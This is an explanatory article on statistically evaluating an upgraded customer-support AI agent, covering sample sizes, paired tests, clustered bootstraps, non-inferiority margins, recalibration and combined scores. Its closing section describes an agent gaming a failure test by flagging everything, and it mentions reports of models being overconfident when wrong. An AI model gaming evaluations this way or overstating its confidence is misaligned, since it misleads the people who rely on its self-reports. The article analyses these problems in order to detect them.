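In the travel company's test, the new version of the support agent got 2.7% of its runs on easy tasks wrong without flagging them, compared with 1.0% for the old version. The team has to work out whether chance could explain the difference, and then whether it is big enough to stop the upgrade.

Scores on small tests vary a lot from one run to the next. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report three runs of one model diagnosing the same 50 difficult scans, with scores of 29.5, 26 and 30. They interpret this as a sign of stability, and the range is small compared with the model's lead over GPT-5, which had scored 15. But the range is 4 points out of 50, or 8 percentage points, and the travel company is looking for a difference of less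 than two percentage points.

### How many easy tasks are enough?

Suppose the team gave each version its own random sample of easy tasks and ran each task once. The number of tasks per version would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two unflagged failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call its *power*. For rates of 1.0% and 2.7%:

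*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0263) / 0.017² ≈ 980

Smaller differences need far more. Telling 1.0% from 1.5% would take about 7,700 tasks per version.

### The same tasks for both versions

If both versions attempt the same tasks, the team has to prepare 980 tasks instead of 1,960. It may need fewer still, because a task on which both versions leave an unflagged failure doesn't affect the difference between them. The formula becomes

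*n* = 7.84 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in rates, here 0.017, and *D* is the share of tasks on which exactly one version leaves an unflagged failure.

| How many of the old version's unflagged failures does the new one share? | *D* | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance would produce | 3.6% | 980 |
| Half | 2.7% | 730 |
| All | 1.7% | 450 |

For results that either pass or fail, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions' results differ. Suppose each version attempts the same 1,000 tasks once, and the old version has 10 unflagged failures and the new one has 27, including 5 tasks where both have one. That leaves 5 tasks where only the old version had an unflagged failure and 22 where only the new one did. If the versions were equally good, each of these 27 tasks would be as likely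 to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 would occur about 0.15% of the time.

A team can't conclude much from a paired comparison with very few pairs. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) compared agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, under matched conditions, and the newer agents generally scored higher. The newer agent did worse in one setting, but the researchers warn against reading much into that result because it came from a single pair. The same caution should apply to their most striking improvement, a medical-triage case in which the score rose from 4.0 to 7.6 out of 10.

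### Variants and repeated runs

The travel company's 5,000 runs per version on easy tasks come from only 200 requests, each with five wordings and five attempts per wording. These runs aren't independent, because an agent that misreads one customer's voucher is likely to misread it again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate error bars for such results, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites it for the point that treating repeated samples as independent makes the error look too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), later work found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

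The team should therefore treat each request, with all its variants and repeats, as one *cluster*. Suppose the 85 additional unflagged failures are spread over the 200 requests like this:

| Change in unflagged failures, out of 25 runs | Requests |
|---|---|
| 3 fewer | 10 |
| 1 fewer | 20 |
| None | 115 |
| 1 more | 39 |
| 4 more | 10 |
| 9 more | 4 |
| 10 more | 2 |

16 requests account for 96 of the new version's 135 unflagged failures. If the random sample had missed a few of those requests, the upgrade would have looked much better.

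A *bootstrap* estimates how much the result depends on which requests are in the sample:

1. Draw 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the runs of each request together, for both versions.
2. Calculate the measure for each version, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
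4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The rest form a 95% interval.

For the requests above, the interval for the increase in the unflagged failure rate is about 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Resampling single runs would have given 1.2 to 2.2, which is about half as wide as it should be. For this comparison, the 5,000 runs carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. If the team wants a narrower interval, it should add new requests before more repeats.

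The same steps give an interval for AUROC or expected calibration error (ECE). The AUROC interval is usually wide on easy tasks because its width depends mainly on how many requests contain a failure, and easy tasks have few. ECE needs more care because resampling adds chance gaps between confidence and success rate, so each resample tends to have a higher ECE than the original data. This increase partly cancels when one version's ECE is subtracted from the other's, so it affects the interval for the difference less.

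A team can check the whole procedure by running the old version twice and comparing the results. The interval for the difference should usually include zero. If it doesn't, something in the test itself is producing differences, such as a tool that changed between runs.

The team will also look at many results at once, including AUROC, ECE and the flag rate for each kind of planted case (requests deliberately made impossible). Out of 20 independent comparisons with no real difference, about one will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest protection is to choose one main measure beforehand and use the rest to explain it. Another option is *Holm's method*, which *evalci* applies automatically. It compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer,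 and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

### When there are no failures

Suppose the new version has no unflagged failures in 300 runs. If its true rate of unflagged failures were 1%, this result would occur about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs is a rule of thumb that gives the same limit.

The true rate may still be above zero, since an agent that leaves one result in 200 wrong and unflagged would pass the same test 22% of the time. The calculation also assumes independent runs. If the 300 runs were five attempts at each of 60 tasks, and the agent always did the same thing on a given task, the limit would be 3 divided by 60, or 5%.

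The team should also count the failures that the agent flagged. If there were no failures, flagged or unflagged, the test gives no evidence of whether the agent would recognise one.

### The largest acceptable loss

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to approve an upgrade. It starts by assuming that the versions are equal, so a test too small to detect a difference seems to support the new version. A *non-inferiority test* starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the team needs evidence to reject that assumption.

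The team first sets a *margin*, the largest worsening it would accept, and then requires the whole 95% interval to lie below it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets the margin before the data are seen, from the smallest difference that matters in practice, and notes that regulators of medical trials require the same.

In *HALT* (2026), the two kinds of test give different results for a method that lets search agents stop searching earlier. The researchers would accept a loss of at most 2 percentage points in correct answers. On one set of questions, the agent needed about 2.6 fewer rounds of searching and lost 0.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 0.8. An ordinary test would find no significant loss, since the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes losses greater than 2 points, so the method failed to meet the researchers' limit.

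*ETA* (2026), which tests a way to speed up customer-service agents, sets its margin differently. The researchers made several comparisons in which an agent's decisions shouldn't change, and used the largest difference they saw as the margin. This keeps them from mistaking noise for an effect, but the travel company can't use the amount of noise to decide how many wrong refunds its customers should tolerate. A noisier test would also widen the margin and let a worse agent pass.

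Suppose the company set its margin at 1 percentage point, or ten more wrong and unchecked results per thousand easy cases. The new version passes only if the whole interval is below that margin. The interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 points, so the new version fails. It is probably worse than the old one, because the interval also excludes zero, but the data don't show whether it is worse by more than a point.

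A margin is useful only if a good upgrade is likely to pass. Suppose the new version is exactly as good as the old one, and its failures cluster in the same way but on different requests. With 200 requests, it would pass about nine times in ten with a 1-point margin, but only about four times in ten with a half-point margin. The company would need around 550 requests to raise the half-point pass rate to eight in ten.

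The result is clearer for the planted cases, where the share the agent flagged fell from 70% to 45%. Even if all five runs of a planted case always agreed, and the two versions' results were unrelated, the interval for that drop would be about 16 to 34 points. False alarms on easy tasks stayed at 10%, so the agent hasn't just become less cautious in general.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the intervals are narrow enough to read, capability may have gone up or down, and self-assessment may have become better or worse.

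| | Self-assessment better | Self-assessment worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability up** | Upgrade. Set the threshold again, since staff may need to check fewer cases. | Don't upgrade tasks that nobody checks until the flags are repaired or replaced. Recalibrate if the agent still ranks its results well. Otherwise, add a separate check or keep the old version for those tasks. |
| **Capability down** | Compare the costs. The new version may suit tasks where an unnoticed mistake is expensive. | Keep the old version and look for the cause, starting with the prompt. If the old version is about to disappear, have staff check more results. |

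The team should judge self-assessment by AUROC and by flag rates on failures and on successes, because ECE can improve simply when the agent succeeds more often.

An upgrade can improve capability while worsening calibration. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinates significantly more, because it is more confident in its wrong answers.

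The bottom-left outcome can leave customers better off, even though the agent succeeds less often. If its success rate falls from 80% to 76% while the share of failures it flags rises from 75% to 85%, unflagged failures fall from 5.0% to 3.6% of all cases. However, staff have to fix more cases themselves, and those customers wait longer.

The support agent belongs in different cells for hard and easy tasks. On hard tasks, capability improved and self-assessment stayed about the same, which favours upgrading. On easy tasks, capability fell slightly and self-assessment became much worse. A single decision for all tasks would be wrong for some of them.

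### Recalibration

If the new version ranks its results well but gives them all too much confidence, the company can correct the numbers. *Platt scaling* is a common way to do this. It converts a confidence *q* to log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), applies a straight line to them, and converts the result back:

log-odds of the corrected confidence = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *q*

The team fits *α* and *β* on cases with known outcomes. A negative *α* lowers every score, and a *β* below 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle.

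An agent might be right 85% of the time when it records a confidence of 0.95 and 30% of the time when it records 0.60. The fitted values are *α* = −1.26 and *β* = 1.02, so the correction is close to a uniform shift. A new case recorded at 0.90 would have passed the company's threshold of 0.80, but its corrected value is 0.73, so staff will now check it.

As long as *β* is positive, the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, the correction therefore gave GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews an ECE of 0.01 but left their AUROC at 0.58.

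Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking, so a team that plans to recalibrate can choose confidence scores by how well they rank successes above failures and ignore how high the scores are. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* combined the estimates made before and after each attempt. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the two gave the best AUROC of any method (0.68), even though it was more overconfident than either estimate alone, with an ECE of 0.44. Taking the lower reduced ECE to 0.32, but AUROC was only 0.57. With 35 successes, those differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

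Recalibration can't help the new support agent on easy tasks, because the agent is right 97% of the time whether it records a confidence of 0.95 or 0.60. A correction fitted on easy cases alone would change both scores to 0.97. ECE would drop to zero and every easy case would pass the threshold, but the unflagged failure rate would rise from 2.7% to 3.0%, because the few failures now flagged by chance would no longer be flagged.

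A correction also applies to only one version of the agent. Across all cases, the old support agent was right 45% of the time when it recorded a confidence of 0.60, and the new one is right 65% of the time at the same score. The team has to fit the correction again after each upgrade and test it on cases it did not use for fitting. Production records alone aren't enough, because staff normally check only flagged cases. The company would have hardly any known outcomes for scores above 0.80, which are the ones it most needs to correct.

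### Other actions

**The company can keep the old version for some tasks.** Its rule for identifying easy tasks uses facts known before the agent starts, such as the number of bookings and cards, so it can send easy cases to the old version and hard ones to the new one. The table applies the test's rates to 10,000 cases, at $5 per check and $60 per unflagged failure.

| | Old version | New version | Old for easy, new for hard |
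|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.4% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Checks | 1,904 | 1,420 | 1,484 |
| Unflagged failures | 320 | 336 | 200 |
| Cost | $28,720 | $27,260 | $19,420 |

The split is better than either version alone, but the company has to maintain two agents and depends on the provider to keep the old model available. The benefit on hard cases is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the drop in unflagged failures from 12% to 6% was measured on just 100 requests. If the five runs of each request always agreed and the two versions' results were unrelated, the confidence interval for the change would run from a 14-point improvement to a 2-point worsening.

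**Setting a new threshold** works when the agent ranks its results well. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested an agent that diagnoses patients from their records. A threshold that flagged about half the cases caught 67 of the 71 wrong diagnoses, and 98.5% of the unflagged diagnoses were right. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, the threshold flagged all but 4.2% of cases, but only 84.3% of the unflagged diagnoses were right. A threshold chosen on complete records therefore did not guarantee the same accuracy on misleading ones.

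The right threshold also depends on the penalty for abstaining. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) tested a rule for passing lung scans to a human reader. The rule passed on no scans when the assumed penalty was 0.5, 5% at 0.3, and 26% to 27% below 0.2. No threshold is much use for the new support agent on easy tasks, where its flags are no better than chance.

The study of lung scans supports adding a separate check that compares refunds with payment records, instead of asking a second model, which may miss the same errors. Four models all missed the nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent.

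**The company can check easy cases at random.** Among the easy results that pass without a flag, about 1.1% are wrong with the old version and 3.0% with the new one. Checking 300 of these at random would cost $1,500 and find about three mistakes at the old rate or nine at the new one. If the company investigated whenever it found at least seven, it would detect the higher rate about four times in five. If the rate were still 1.1%, it would get a false alarm about once in twenty checks. The checks also provide outcomes needed for recalibration.

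**The company can run a trial of the new version alongside the old one.** It can give the new version a random share of live easy cases and have staff check all its results before they reach customers. The sample-size formula applies here too, so 100 cases without a complaint would prove little. The team should decide in advance when the trial will end. If it checks the results daily and stops as soon as they seem good, it will approve bad versions more often than the 95% interval implies.

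### One score or several?

The best argument for combining the measures into one score is that the team eventually has to approve or reject the upgrade. If the team fixes the formula beforehand, nobody can choose whichever measure happened to improve. To set the formula, the company also has to state how many extra checks it would accept to prevent one wrong refund. If the score subtracts points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, a model gains nothing from blind guessing.

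RadLE 2.0 (2026), the successor to the radiology test above, uses such a score. For each of its 200 cases, models rate their confidence in their diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Human radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models scored 758.

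That model was Claude Fable 5, and a hospital going by the main score alone would choose it. But Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying when to hand a case to a person. A hospital where a radiologist reviews every scan might reasonably prefer Gemini 3 Pro, while one that wants to leave some scans to the software might choose Muse Spark 1.1.

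The scoring rule may also encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model gains *s* points for a right diagnosis and loses *s* for a wrong one, with *s* rising with its stated confidence. (The Decoder states that the stakes are equal only for high confidence, so applying this to every confidence level is an assumption.) If the diagnosis has a probability *p* of being right, the average score is *s*(2*p* − 1), which is positive and grows with *s* whenever *p* is above 50%. A model would therefore maximize its average score by claiming full confidence in a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right, since that earns 2 points on average when 10 are at stake and only 1 when 5 are. The rule rewards declining when a diagnosis is probably wrong, but it doesn't reward distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance. The Brier score doesn't have this problem.

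A combined score can also hide a loss on easy tasks. The new support agent saves $1,460 per 10,000 cases, based on the cost figures in the table above, but it leaves 136 more failures on easy cases unflagged. The savings come from fewer checks and better results on hard cases. Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on the $60 figure, which is a guess about how customers react to mistakes that nobody at the company has noticed.

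Princeton University's overall reliability score excludes safety because breaking a rule is a different kind of problem from performing unreliably. The travel company could similarly compare costs only among versions that have already passed the non-inferiority test on easy tasks. Otherwise, a large enough saving could outweigh any number of unnoticed mistakes.

### Flagging everything

An agent that flags every case passes any test based on unflagged failures alone, but the travel company would notice the $50,000 cost of checking 10,000 cases. Partial over-flagging is harder to spot. If an agent with a 98% success rate flags half its easy cases at random, its unflagged failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, even though it can't recognise its mistakes. Someone adjusting the prompt to pass the test could cause this accidentally, for example by telling the agent to flag anything it isn't completely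 sure about.

A team can see this by reporting the flag rate on successes next to the flag rate on failures. The random flagger flags 50% of both, and the new support agent flags 10% of both on easy tasks.

Some medical tests of AI models already measure both how often a model answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it should answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports the share of 154 unanswerable questions that a model answers and the share of 460 answerable ones that it declines. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) also separates these errors, as *over-commitment* and *over-abstention*. It counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong, so a model can't improve its accuracy by failing to give a usable answer on difficult cases. RadLE 2.0's handover index includes the share of cases that a model handles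 alone, so Muse Spark 1.1 can't have come first by handing over every case.

The travel company can set a second margin for false alarms, for example by allowing the share of correct easy results that the agent flags to rise by at most 2 percentage points. It should also require a flag to name a specific problem, such as a missing payment. Otherwise, an agent that ends every message with "please double-check this refund" would get credit for catching all its mistakes.
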